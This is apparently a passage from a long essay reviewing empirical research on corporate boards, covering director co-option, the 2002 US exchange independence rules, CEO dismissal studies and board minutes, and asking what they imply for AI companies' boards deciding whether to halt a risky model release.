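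Even a perfect measure of investors' expectations would not measure safety. If an AI company appoints a director known for insisting on long tests before release, its shares may fall because investors expect delays, although the appointment protects everyone else. Appointing a director who is the chief executive's friend and would approve every release might raise the price. The price reactions are still relevant to stop decisions, but only indirectly. They suggest that investors expect the chief executive's acquaintances to challenge him or her less, and a director who does not challenge a chief executive over a bad merger is unlikely to do so over a dangerous model.

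### When a shared past helps

Directors who have worked together may trust each other and settle matters faster. Cai and colleagues found that companies with complicated businesses or fast-changing markets were more likely to appoint people with ties to the board, and that investors welcomed those appointments more. Ties also helped candidates who differed from the existing directors. A tie to a director raised the odds that an all-male board would appoint a woman by 32%, and the odds that a board would appoint someone from another industry by 56%.

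Schmidt found that social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with better merger results when the company mainly needed advice from its board, and with worse results when it mainly needed monitoring. Kang and co-authors found that companies with more such ties produced more patents.

An AI company needs advice, innovation and monitoring at the same time. Few people understand the most capable models, and many of those people have probably worked together, so a rule against all prior ties would exclude some of the directors best able to judge a safety test. A more sensible rule would restrict directors' ties with the chief executive and allow ties among the other directors. This is difficult in practice, because 33% of the new directors in the working paper had a tie to the chief executive, and nearly all of those also had a tie to someone else on the board.

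A chief executive's connections can also influence directors after they join the board. *The importance of network recommendations in the director labor market* found that directors were more likely to gain further board seats if their current chief executive was well connected, especially at companies within the chief executive's network. This help mattered most to directors with weaker prospects. Such a director risks losing it by voting against the chief executive, even if the two had never met before the appointment.

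Hwang and Kim found that directors with social ties to a new chief executive became more common the longer that executive stayed. Cai and colleagues found that boards with a larger share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took office were more likely to choose another of the chief executive's acquaintances. A typical increase in that share raised the odds by 8.6%.

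## Boards filled during the chief executive's tenure: the co-option studies

If chief executives gain friendlier directors as board vacancies are filled, monitoring should weaken over their tenure even when the proportion of formally independent directors stays the same. Coles and colleagues tested this idea, and later researchers have used their measures.

### Co-option on a ten-seat board

Besides co-option and non-co-opted independence, Coles and colleagues use a tenure-weighted form of co-option:

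tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors ÷ years served by all directors

The measure gives more weight to co-opted directors who have served longer, on the reasoning that they gain influence the longer they work alongside the chief executive. A co-opted director who joined last month therefore adds almost nothing to it.

Suppose a new chief executive joins a board of ten, alongside seven independent directors, one gray director and one other executive. Every year, starting soon after the chief executive arrives, the longest-serving independent director retires and a new one takes the seat. At the end of any year, the seven independent directors have served between one and seven years. The gray director and the other executive had each served five years when the chief executive arrived, and both stay.

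| End of year | Formal independence | Co-option | Tenure-weighted co-option | Non-co-opted independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 2% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 13% | 40% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 28% | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 47% | 0% |

After five years, for example, the five newcomers have served 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 years and all ten members together have served 53, so the newcomers account for 28% of the total. Formal independence stays the same throughout, but from the second year on, the independent directors who predate the chief executive hold at most five of the ten seats and can no longer outvote the rest of the board.

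*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) used records of American companies from 1918 to 2011 and found that, on average, a third of directors are replaced when a new chief executive takes over. After that, the share of formally independent directors fell by only 0.14 percentage points per year of the chief executive's tenure. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. The bargaining model's prediction of declining independence is therefore barely true of formal independence. If chief executives do gain influence, it must mostly be through which independent directors sit on the board.

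### Dismissals and share returns

Coles and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of members were independent, 47% were co-opted, meaning they had joined after the chief executive took office, and 34% were independent and not co-opted. Co-option and formal independence were almost unrelated across companies (a correlation of −0.07), so a company could score well on one and badly on the other.

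The study mainly tested whether boards with more co-opted directors respond less to poor results. Because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, it counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. About 2.5% of chief executives left this way each year. The study related these departures to how far the company's shares had beaten or trailed the market over the previous year. It compared each company with itself in other years (company fixed effects), which removes lasting differences between companies.

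Turnover-performance sensitivity was −1.33 on a board with average co-option, −0.48 on a board one standard deviation higher, where about eight directors in ten are co-opted, and −0.09 on a fully co-opted board. A negative figure means that dismissal becomes more likely as returns get worse. If the shares do ten percentage points worse against the market, the chance of dismissal rises by about 13% on the average board (for instance, from 2.5% to 2.8% a year), by about 5% on the more co-opted board and by about 1% on the fully co-opted one. Formal independence had no significant effect on the sensitivity.

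These estimates come from only 2,152 company-years, because comparing each company only with itself excludes companies that never had a forced departure. When Coles and colleagues instead compared companies within the same industry, they had a much larger sample and got very similar results.

Forced departures depend less on share returns when boards are more co-opted, but they are not rarer. The regression also includes co-option on its own, with a large positive coefficient of 3.8. At equal returns, a board that is one standard deviation more co-opted has more than three times the odds of losing its chief executive before he or she turns 60. Coles and colleagues had reasoned that, for a given performance, a chief executive with a co-opted board should be less likely to be fired, but their coefficients imply the opposite at any realistic return.

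Part of the explanation is probably mechanical, because co-option rises during a chief executive's term and departures always come at the end of it. Comparing different years at the same company will therefore tend to link departures with high co-option, and controlling for tenure may not fully correct this.

The coefficient also affects how to read the main result. With an average board, a chief executive has a 2.5% chance of being forced out, and share returns ten points lower add about 0.3 percentage points. With a board one standard deviation more co-opted, the chance starts at about 8%, and the same difference in returns adds about 0.4 points. The increase is less than half as large relative to the starting chance, but it is no smaller in percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence that share returns explain fewer of the departures at companies with co-opted boards than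 that these boards keep failing chief executives in their jobs.

### Pay, investment and the independent newcomers

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives, but they set their pay every year. Moving from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board was associated with about 22% higher pay. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay, or about $345,000 a year. Coles and colleagues found no sign that this extra pay compensated chief executives for the risk of having more of their pay depend on the share price. If anything, pay was slightly less sensitive to the share price where co-option was higher.

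Companies whose boards were more co-opted also invested more. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with capital spending about 3% higher than average, and full co-option with spending about 10% higher than no co-option. This is the weakest of the three findings. When Coles and colleagues replaced the company and year effects with industry-year effects, which compare companies in the same industry in the same year, the link was no longer significant. They also could not tell whether the extra investment was wasteful. They cite work by Pan and co-authors, who found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions later in a chief executive's tenure, and that this decline was related to the chief executive's control of the board.

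Some co-opted directors are executives or gray directors, who are not expected to be strict monitors, so Coles and colleagues looked at independent and non-independent co-opted directors separately. Independent co-opted directors were associated with a weaker link between returns and the chief executive's dismissal, higher chief executive pay that depended less on the share price, and more investment. Non-independent ones were also associated with a weaker link between returns and dismissal and with more investment, but had no clear relation to pay. Formal independence did not seem to make a co-opted director a stricter monitor.

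The results were the opposite for independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive. Where they held more of the seats, dismissal depended more on returns, pay was lower and more closely tied to the share price, and investment was lower. Although many of these directors had chosen the chief executive themselves, the evidence suggests that they judge the chief executive more strictly than directors who arrive later.

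Coles and colleagues checked two other possible explanations. Newcomers might monitor less because they do not yet know the company, but the results held after controlling for directors' average tenure. Co-option might also simply reflect the chief executive's involvement in selecting directors, as Shivdasani and Yermack defined it. The share of companies with such involvement fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Co-option was only weakly correlated with this involvement (0.11), and the effects of co-option remained when the equations included both.

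### Using the 2002 exchange rules to look for cause

Companies with co-opted boards may differ from others in ways that change over time, and comparing a company with itself does not remove those differences. A company going through a difficult period might, for instance, recruit new directors and pay more to keep its chief executive. Coles and colleagues therefore used the stock exchange rules of 2002, which required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The rules were intended to make boards stricter, but companies that fell short generally added new independent directors, which raised co-option because these directors joined under the sitting chief executive.

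The rules came with many other changes, such as board meetings without management present, that could have affected pay and dismissals directly. A simple comparison of companies before and after 2002 would mix up those changes with the effect of co-option. Coles and colleagues estimated it in two steps:

1. They measured the relation between co-option and, say, pay after 2002 at the companies that had to change.
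2. They subtracted the change in that relation after 2002 at companies that already complied, which they took to be the effect of everything else in the reforms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the relation was 0.5 after 2002 at the companies that had to change, and rose from 0.2 to 0.3 at the others. The estimated effect of co-option would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

| Outcome | Ordinary estimate | Estimate using the 2002 rules |
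|---|---|---|
| How far co-option weakens the link between returns and dismissal | 2.00, significant at the 1% level | 8.92, significant only at the 10% level |
| Pay | 0.23, significant at the 1% level | 0.84, significant at the 1% level |
| Link between pay and share price | Not significant | Not significant |
| Investment | 0.006, significant at the 5% level | 0.010, not significant |

The new estimates for dismissal, pay and investment have the same signs as before but are much less precise. The margin of error on the dismissal estimate runs from slightly below zero to nearly ten times the ordinary estimate. The pay estimate is statistically significant but suspiciously large, because it implies that a fully co-opted board pays its chief executive more than twice as much as a board with no co-opted directors.

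The method also assumes that the other reforms had the same effect on both groups of companies, although the companies that had to change may have had weaker oversight to begin with and more to gain from reform. The second assumption is that differences in co-option at those companies after 2002 came from the rules and not from anything else that affects pay or dismissals. This is hard to accept for a period that runs to 2010, because directors would have retired and companies would have changed chief executives for the usual reasons.

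### What counts as a dismissal

The results on dismissal also depend on treating every departure before age 60 as forced and every later one as voluntary. This rule wrongly counts a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job as fired and a 62-year-old whom the board pushes out as retired. More careful methods also disagree with one another. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, compared three datasets that other researchers had used to identify dismissals and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 between them. They also warn that age-based rules can misclassify departures.

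An age limit on recorded dismissals could also make co-opted boards appear to respond less to poor returns, even if their directors were as strict as any others. Long-serving chief executives tend to be older and to have more co-opted boards. Once they pass 60, their departures are not recorded as dismissals, however poor the returns.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimate how many departures poor performance causes without classifying individual departures. They assume that departures at the best-performing companies have nothing to do with poor results, and that any higher rate elsewhere is due to worse performance. In one version of their estimate, 7.7% of chief executives leave in a year when performance is in the top tenth and 18.7% when it is in the bottom tenth. The rate of departures caused by performance in the bottom tenth is therefore (18.7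 − 7.7) ÷ (100 − 7.7), or about 12%. The denominator excludes chief executives who would have left that year anyway.

By this method, between 38% and 55% of all departures are due to performance, about twice the proportion that earlier studies had classed as forced. The difference is greatest for chief executives who have been in office longest:

| Year in office | Departures classed as forced | Departures due to performance |
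|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% a year | 7.0% a year |
| 7–8 | 3.3% a year | 6.2% a year |
| 17 or later | 1.0% a year | 5.3% a year |

The first column uses a common classification based on press reports and age, which counts few departures after 60 as forced. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the steep fall in that column to the classification, whereas other researchers had seen the fall as a sign that chief executives become entrenched. They also found that founders were no less likely than other chief executives to leave after poor results.

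These figures include chief executives who left voluntarily, so they cannot prove that boards acted. That matters little for a company's future earnings, since the chief executive is gone either way, but it matters more for a stop decision, where directors may have to overrule a chief executive who does not intend to leave.

### Co-option or time in office?

Co-option rises with time in office, so any effect of a long tenure could look like an effect of co-option. Directors who have had ten years to judge the chief executive should give less weight to one bad year, as in Hermalin's model, even if they feel no loyalty. Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014), in *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, found that performance-related dismissals become less likely as tenure lengthens, and noted that this fits both learning about ability and weak governance.

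Coles and colleagues tried to separate co-option from tenure in three ways. They included tenure in every equation, calculated residual co-option (the part of co-option that a linear relation with tenure does not predict), and dropped co-option and used tenure alone to see whether it gave the same results.

For pay and investment, residual co-option adds little to the first test. Those equations already include tenure, and residual co-option is co-option minus a constant and a multiple of tenure, so the two measures must have nearly the same coefficient (0.227 and 0.223 for pay). The third test is more informative. Tenure alone had no effect on pay or investment, so co-option's association with them must reflect something else.

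The results for dismissal are less reassuring. The original equation let co-option, but not tenure, change the board's response to returns, so residual co-option tests whether the original result reflected tenure. A one-standard-deviation rise in residual co-option cut the sensitivity of dismissal to returns by 28%, from −1.17 to −0.84, compared with 64% for ordinary co-option. The result for residual co-option was significant only at the 10% level, and lost significance (p = 0.195) when Coles and colleagues also let other governance features, such as board size, change the response. Tenure-weighted co-option remained significant in both cases. But tenure alone also weakened the link between returns and dismissal, much as co-option did.

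Residual co-option does not remove tenure entirely either, because co-option is not linearly related to tenure. In the example, co-option stops rising after seven years, when every independent director is a newcomer, but tenure keeps increasing.

Jenter and Lewellen provide evidence against both explanations. If boards gradually learned how able their chief executive was, or if co-option made them more lenient, departures should depend less on performance as tenure lengthens. They found little or no such decline for at least the first ten years. Most of the estimated effects of recent performance were larger in years 7 to 11 than in years 2 to 4. Boards also gave most weight to performance in the past three or four years and almost none to earlier performance. The results were similar when they used only departures classed as forced.

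This is a serious challenge to the co-option result, because many boards must have become heavily co-opted within ten years. It does not directly refute that result, because Jenter and Lewellen did not measure co-option. Boards whose chief executives have served equally long can differ widely in how many directors joined during that time, and Coles and colleagues were trying to isolate that difference.

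Some long-serving chief executives seem to be protected by something other than talent. Graham and colleagues studied chief executives who died suddenly in office, much as Fracassi and Tate had used the deaths of directors. They classed chief executives as powerful if they had founded the company, also chaired the board or had been in the job for a relatively long time. Share prices did about 3% better after the death of a powerful chief executive than after the death of a less powerful one. If power came only from being hard to replace, as in the bargaining model, shares should have done worse after a powerful chief executive died. The test combines several sources of power, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the choice of directors.

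The evidence is therefore strongest for pay, where the result held in both the separate test of tenure and the imperfect test using the 2002 rules. It is weaker for dismissal, which matters more to a board that may need to stop its chief executive. Pay is still relevant, because a board that regularly gives its chief executive generous terms is probably not used to saying no.

### Later studies and the case for co-opted boards

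Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, also found that chief executives' dismissal and pay depended less on performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors, but that these companies produced more innovation. The paper's explanation is that a chief executive who is safe from dismissal after one bad year can take on projects that may fail or take a long time to pay off. Coles and colleagues had reported preliminary signs of a similar benefit. Co-option was higher at companies that spent heavily on research, and among such companies it was associated with a higher market value relative to assets.

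AI developers spend heavily on research, so this argument may apply to them more than to most companies. But protection from dismissal would help both a chief executive who delays a profitable release because of a safety concern and one who releases a model over the objections of the company's own testers. The innovation studies count successful projects but do not measure harm to outsiders.

Co-opted directors may not all behave alike. *Co-opted Directors and Board Effectiveness* reports that boards with a larger proportion of co-opted men met less often, but finds no such pattern for co-opted women. The number of meetings is a crude measure of monitoring, since boards also meet more often when the company is in trouble.

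The mix of old and new directors may matter as well as the number of newcomers. Li and Wahid, in *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness*, found that dismissal depended more on performance where directors had served for widely varying lengths of time. A company can arrange this by staggering appointments and retirements so that some directors who joined before the chief executive always remain. On the ten-seat board in the example, keeping three of the original independent directors would hold non-co-opted independence at 30% for as long as they stayed. Those three could not dismiss the chief executive on their own, but they could question a release and ask for a vote on it. The drawbacks are that long-serving directors may grow close to the chief executive, and that a fast-moving company such as an AI developer would have fewer seats for people who understand its latest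 systems.

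## Natural experiments: what changed when independent boards and nominating committees were required

The exchange rules that Coles and colleagues used to study co-option also provide a natural experiment on board independence, because they required some companies to change their boards while others already complied.

### What the exchanges required

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. The Act required audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, to consist of independent directors. The two main exchanges, NYSE and Nasdaq, then proposed wider rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved NYSE's version in November 2003, and companies had to comply during 2004 or, in some cases, by the end of 2005.

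The 2026 edition of NYSE's manual still contains the main requirements:

- Independent directors must make up a majority of the board.
- A nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors must select the candidates for the board, or recommend them to the board.
- A pay committee made up entirely of independent directors must evaluate the chief executive and set his or her pay, alone or with the other independent directors.

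Directors who were not managers also had to meet regularly without management. Nasdaq's rules were looser, because a company without a nominating or pay committee could leave decisions on nominations and pay to a majority of its independent directors.

The rules would not have changed much at Enron, where 11 of the 14 directors were independent when the company collapsed (Tung 2011, *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*).

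Controlled companies, in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, are exempt from all three requirements in the list if they disclose that they are using the exemption. Their chief executives may sit on the nominating committee, and their boards need not have an independent majority. They must still have an independent audit committee and hold the sessions without management.

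The exemption depends on holding a majority of the votes, which doesn't require a majority of the shares. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only slightly more than 9% of the shares. If the founder later loses the majority of the votes, the company has a year to comply in full with the rules it was exempt from.

A newly public company gets a similar grace period. Its nominating committee needs only one independent member at first, an independent majority within 90 days, and only independent members within a year. The chief executive can therefore help choose directors during the first months, even if no one controls the vote.

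### Dismissals after poor returns

In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2015) used the rules to test whether independent directors monitor more strictly. They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and classified each by its board at the end of 2001, before the exchanges proposed the rules. At the end of 2001, 25% lacked an independent majority and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee.

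They then compared companies that had to change with similar ones that already complied. They estimated each company's chance of falling short of a rule from its size, share volatility, chief executive's tenure and other characteristics, and matched companies in the same industry with close estimates. The table gives the percentage of chief executives whom boards forced out each year, in the third of cases where a company's shares had done worst against the market over the previous year.

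| Companies | Before the rules | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Had to create an independent majority | 3.48% | 8.50% |
| Already had an independent majority | 5.43% | 4.66% |
| Had to make the nominating committee fully independent | 4.53% | 6.39% |
| Already had a fully independent nominating committee | 6.16% | 3.57% |

The rate rose by 5.02 percentage points at companies that had to create an independent majority and fell by 0.77 points at those that already had one. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between these changes, 5.02 + 0.77 = 5.79 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the rule the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

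The estimate for the nominating committee, 4.45 points, depends more on that assumption. Of this, 1.86 points come from more dismissals at companies that had to change, and the other 2.59 come from fewer dismissals at companies that already complied. Guo and Masulis suggest that boards may have become more cautious about dismissing chief executives during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. If that caution would have affected the two groups differently even without the requirement, the estimate is wrong by the difference.

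Another oddity is that companies that had to create an independent majority ended up with a much higher rate than companies that had always had one. If independence simply made boards stricter, the two rates should have converged. The new directors may have removed chief executives whom earlier boards had protected, in which case part of the effect would have faded once those executives were gone.

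A fuller analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes in the economy, gave similar results. Before the rules, when a company without an independent majority went from beating the market by 23 percentage points to trailing it by 20, the chance that its chief executive would be forced out rose by 1.5 points. The board rule added 2.4 points to that increase. For the nominating committee rule, the figures were 1.7 points before and about 2 points added. These are large effects, because boards forced out only about 2% of chief executives in an average year.

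The effects of the two rules are hard to separate, because 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee. But 564 of the 925 companies with an independent majority lacked a fully independent nominating committee, so they needed to change only the committee. Among the 925, chief executive dismissal became more sensitive to returns at the companies that had to make this change. Who selects the directors therefore seems to matter even when most of the board is already independent.

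Only 15 companies had an independent nominating committee without an independent board majority, so the effect of the board rule is harder to isolate. Guo and Masulis estimated the effects of both rules in one equation, using differences in when companies complied with each. The board rule still had an effect, though it was only marginally significant in some versions of the equation.

Chief executives had sat on 68% of the nominating committees that were not fully independent. Dismissal became more sensitive to share returns at these companies than at those where only other executives or gray directors had to leave the committee. The result for earnings was not significant. The result for share returns suggests that removing a chief executive from the committee has an effect, at least on dismissals after poor returns. The earlier comparison by Shivdasani and Yermack could not show whether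 it would.

Two checks support the main findings. Companies that had to change their audit or pay committees showed no significant change in dismissals, which counts against the idea that all badly governed companies were catching up after the scandals. Guo and Masulis also simulated 5,000 random rule changes and found that few produced effects as strong as those of the real rules. They classify departures using press reports and age, a method with the problems that Jenter and Lewellen identified. But those errors could explain the results only if they changed by different amounts in the two groups after the rules took effect.

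Guo and Masulis describe a study by Knyazeva and co-authors that found similar results using differences in how many potential directors live near each company. Companies whose boards were more independent for this reason performed better and dismissed chief executives more readily after poor performance. The study left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from anywhere, so it is a weaker guide to a large AI developer.

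These findings and the estimate by Coles and colleagues that co-option weakens the link between returns and dismissal can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Newly added independent directors may have been stricter than the executives and gray directors they replaced, but less strict than independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office.

### Pay: a result that depended on two companies

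*CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (Chhaochharia and Grinstein, 2009) found that, under the same rules, chief executives' pay fell about 17% more at companies whose boards had to change than at companies that already complied, and concluded that independent boards restrain pay. *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that two of the 865 companies, Apple and Fossil, accounted for 74% of the effect.

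Guthrie and colleagues point out that neither Apple nor Fossil, a watchmaker, is a case of a board holding down the pay of a greedy chief executive. At Apple, Steve Jobs's pay fell from $600 million in 2000, when he received a large grant of share options, to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. The options turned out to be worthless, but his Apple shares gained $465 million in value from 2003 to 2005. At Fossil, Kosta Kartsotis proposed cutting his own pay from $255,000 to almost nothing. He and his brother, who had founded the company and chaired its board, owned about 30% of the shares.

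Pay studies usually measure proportional changes, so a fall to $1 has enormous weight. Cutting pay from $600 million to $1 is like halving it 29 times. Without the two companies, the estimated fall in pay shrinks from 17% to about 4% and is no longer statistically significant.

Guthrie and colleagues also found that pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees independent, especially where large shareholders were well placed to monitor the board. This counts against the view that independent directors hold pay down. It fits Hermalin's argument that chief executives will want more pay when a stricter board makes their jobs less secure, but it could also mean that the new committees were no tougher than the old ones.

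### When outside directors help and when they hurt

In the bargaining model, a company may already have the board that suits it, in which case forcing it to change can only do harm. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this in *When are outside directors effective?* by looking at company performance after the reforms. In their theory, outsiders are more willing than insiders to oppose the chief executive but know less about the company. Outside control is therefore better for shareholders when outsiders can learn about the company easily enough, and inside control is better when they can't. Chief executives who dislike dissent will keep insiders in control at some companies where outsiders would do better, so a rule that brings in outsiders should help those companies and hurt others.

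Performance improved when outsiders joined the boards of companies that were easy to learn about, and worsened when they joined the boards of companies that were hard to learn about. Companies counted as easier to learn about when more analysts followed them, and when the analysts' earnings forecasts were more accurate and closer to one another.

In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of outside directors went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. Market value relative to assets was 11% higher in the first case and 17.8% lower in the second. On average, adding outsiders made no difference, which may be why earlier studies found no reliable link between independent boards and performance.

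The results suggest that some boards had too few outsiders, perhaps because the chief executive wanted it that way, while others probably had good reason to rely on insiders.

For an AI company, it matters which information outsiders struggle to get, and the three measures cover only how well they can predict earnings. Dozens of analysts might forecast an AI developer's revenue accurately without knowing anything about what its next model could do. Outside directors could then monitor the company's finances well but judge its safety tests poorly. As in the share-price studies, delaying a dangerous release would also count against a board.

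Directors' sudden deaths offer another natural experiment. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died suddenly. Fracassi and Tate found that company value rose when an independent director with a tie to the chief executive left. Investors may therefore value independent directors, but not those who are close to the chief executive. The fall in share prices could also reflect the loss of the director's advice or contacts, so it does not isolate the value of monitoring.

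### Separating the chair from the chief executive

The chair of a board usually runs its meetings and has a large say in the agenda. The chief executive was also the chair in 66% of the observations in Guo and Masulis's sample. The exchange rules do not require companies to separate the two roles, so no comparable natural experiment exists for American companies.

Guo and Masulis found that boards were less likely to force out chief executives who also chaired them, after allowing for the company's performance and the chief executive's age, tenure and voting power. But companies tend to make chief executives chair after they have lasted in the job, and boards that have just removed a chief executive often split the roles. Either habit would produce a link between holding both roles and job security, even if chairing the board did not protect chief executives from removal.

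Companies may also treat a separate chair as a substitute for an independent board. In 2001, the chief executive chaired the board at 61% of companies without an independent majority and 72% of companies with one. Comparing companies with and without a separate chair therefore also picks up differences in board independence, and the two effects could cancel each other out.

The closest thing to a test comes from Britain, where the Cadbury committee recommended in the 1990s that companies separate the roles of chair and chief executive and appoint more outside directors. Guo and Masulis report that Dahya and co-authors found the dismissal of chief executives became more closely tied to performance at companies that adopted the recommendations. Adoption was voluntary, so the companies that chose it may already have wanted stricter boards. Because the recommendations came as a package, it is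 also hard to tell from this result how much a separate chair matters on its own.

A separate chair could still matter to a stop decision, because a chief executive who chairs the board can leave a model's release off the agenda. The case for a separate chair at an AI company rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measured effects.

### The nominating committee as a remedy

The rules changed who sits on nominating committees. In Guo and Masulis's sample, the share of companies with a fully independent committee rose by 43 percentage points between 2001 and 2005. The rules probably also made boards more willing to dismiss chief executives after very poor returns. One plausible reason is that directors no longer need the chief executive's goodwill to be renominated, which would also make it easier for them to disagree with the chief executive about safety.

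The rules still leave the chief executive several ways to influence the list of candidates. The full board, including the chief executive, approves the criteria the committee must follow. The committee may choose the nominees or only recommend them to the full board, where the chief executive has a vote. The rules also let the chief executive meet candidates or suggest names, which Ferri and colleagues found to be common.

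Chief executives can also influence nominations through search firms. NYSE's commentary advises that only the nominating committee should be able to hire and dismiss a search firm and approve its fees. That protects the committee from a firm that works for management, but the chief executive can still describe the ideal candidate to the firm, and the firm may still want other business from the company.

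The committee also has to rely on a narrow definition of independence. Tung describes a 2003 case in which Oracle, a software company, set up a committee of two Stanford University professors to decide how to handle a lawsuit against its directors. The defendants included another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two, and a Stanford graduate who had directed millions of dollars in donations to the university. Oracle's chief executive had also given Stanford millions and was considering further gifts. A Delaware judge doubted that the professors could be impartial and rejected their request to dismiss the suit.

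Tung notes that the same two professors could still have qualified as independent directors under the NYSE's rules, because donations of any size to a director's university or charity do not automatically disqualify the director. AI companies fund academic research, and many of the people who understand AI safety work at universities or nonprofits, so a safety expert on an AI company's board could easily be in a similar position.

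American rules also don't depend on when a director joined. Britain's corporate governance code stops counting directors as independent after nine years, according to NYSE's *Board Structure and Composition* (2025). This could increase co-option, because once a chief executive has been in office for nine years, the only directors who still count as independent are those who joined later.

Chief executives can also respond to a stricter board by appointing executives who have ties to them. *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, by Kim and Lu, compared companies that the rules affected with companies that they did not. Chief executives at the affected companies filled more of their top management with former colleagues and people they had hired or promoted themselves. At an AI company, these executives would brief the board on a model's test results and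 help decide which concerns reached it. An independent nominating committee might therefore make directors more willing to act but less well informed.

The evidence on dismissals also comes almost entirely from companies in serious trouble. When Guo and Masulis divided their sample into fifths by share returns, the effect of both rules appeared in the bottom fifth, where shares had trailed the market by 45% on average. Neither rule had a significant effect in the next fifth, where shares trailed by 17%. In the best-performing third, companies that had to change their boards or committees forced out only about 0.6% of their chief executives per year after the rules took effect. An AI company with a powerful new model is more likely to be in the top third than in the bottom fifth.

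After terrible returns, directors can also expect many shareholders to support dismissing the chief executive. But directors considering whether to stop an AI project may have only a disputed internal test as evidence, and the chief executive's record may be excellent by every public measure.

Dismissals for misconduct are a closer comparison to a decision to stop AI work. Hewlett-Packard's Mark Hurd left in 2010 for violating the company's business standards, although its shares had beaten the market by 101% during his five years in charge. Guo and Masulis left such cases out of their main analysis, but they found that dismissals for legal or similar violations became more frequent after the reforms at companies that had to create an independent majority, relative to other companies. This is some evidence that independent directors will act on more than bad returns. But regulators were pressing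 companies to investigate themselves in those years, and the directors were judging past conduct against existing laws and company codes, whereas there is often no agreed standard for deciding to stop AI work.

The exchange rules contain one provision that an AI company could copy for safety. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be able to understand financial statements, or learn to soon after joining, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. No equivalent rule requires any director to understand the dangers of the company's products.

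## Inside the boardroom: minutes, votes, interviews and laboratory experiments

Outsiders can see whom a board dismisses and what it pays executives, but they rarely see what directors ask, say and vote for in meetings. A decision to stop an AI project would depend on those discussions and votes. Some researchers have obtained minutes or voting records, which show how directors acted on real decisions but omit anything they settled beforehand. Surveys and interviews can reveal private pressure, though directors may describe their own conduct too favorably. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, but the stakes are small and the volunteers are not directors.

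### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, analysed one year of minutes, from between 2007 and 2009, for each of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what each person said at 402 board and committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 items of business by hand.

| What the board did | How often |
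|---|---|
| Discussed a supervisory matter, such as accounts, audits or staff benefits | About 67% of items |
| Had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative, such as revising a proposal | 8.1% of items |
| Voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |

In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once, but boards were more assertive on some subjects than on others. In a longer draft, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that boards rejected all or part of 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1% of those on business matters. One board spent two meetings on which employees should get a company car, and then wrote a new policy. When another company had to replace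 a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. If a board learned of an AI model's release in this way, no director would have a chance to vote against it.

Two boards also responded very differently when their chief executives asked them to approve similar, costly early-retirement plans. One board accepted a single total without learning which costs it included. The other received detailed figures, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and approved the plan only at its next meeting. Across the eleven companies, the share of items on which the board asked for more information ranged from 1% to 21%.

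Even a board that asks questions may learn little if the chief executive stops reporting to it, as the theory of friendly boards predicts when directors monitor closely. At one company, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped giving them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that they wanted someone else. They forced him out, and he took a job elsewhere. The company's announcement thanked him for his contribution and gave no sign that the board had forced him to leave.

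A chief executive can also discourage disagreement by treating it as a lack of confidence. At two companies, the board thought that the proposed annual budget needed large cuts. One board made the chief executive prepare a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved it unchanged. The chief executive of an AI company could respond the same way to directors who only wanted another month of testing before a release, and they would then have to decide whether they were willing to lose him or her.

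Government ministers, not chief executives, had appointed these directors, and the law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board. Loyalty to a chief executive who had appointed them therefore cannot explain why they so rarely voted against management. This suggests that outside appointment alone may not produce a board that resists management. However, the directors had little to gain from opposing management, since they earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and their reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company did. The sample is also narrow, covering eleven companies in one small country, most of them wholly state-owned.

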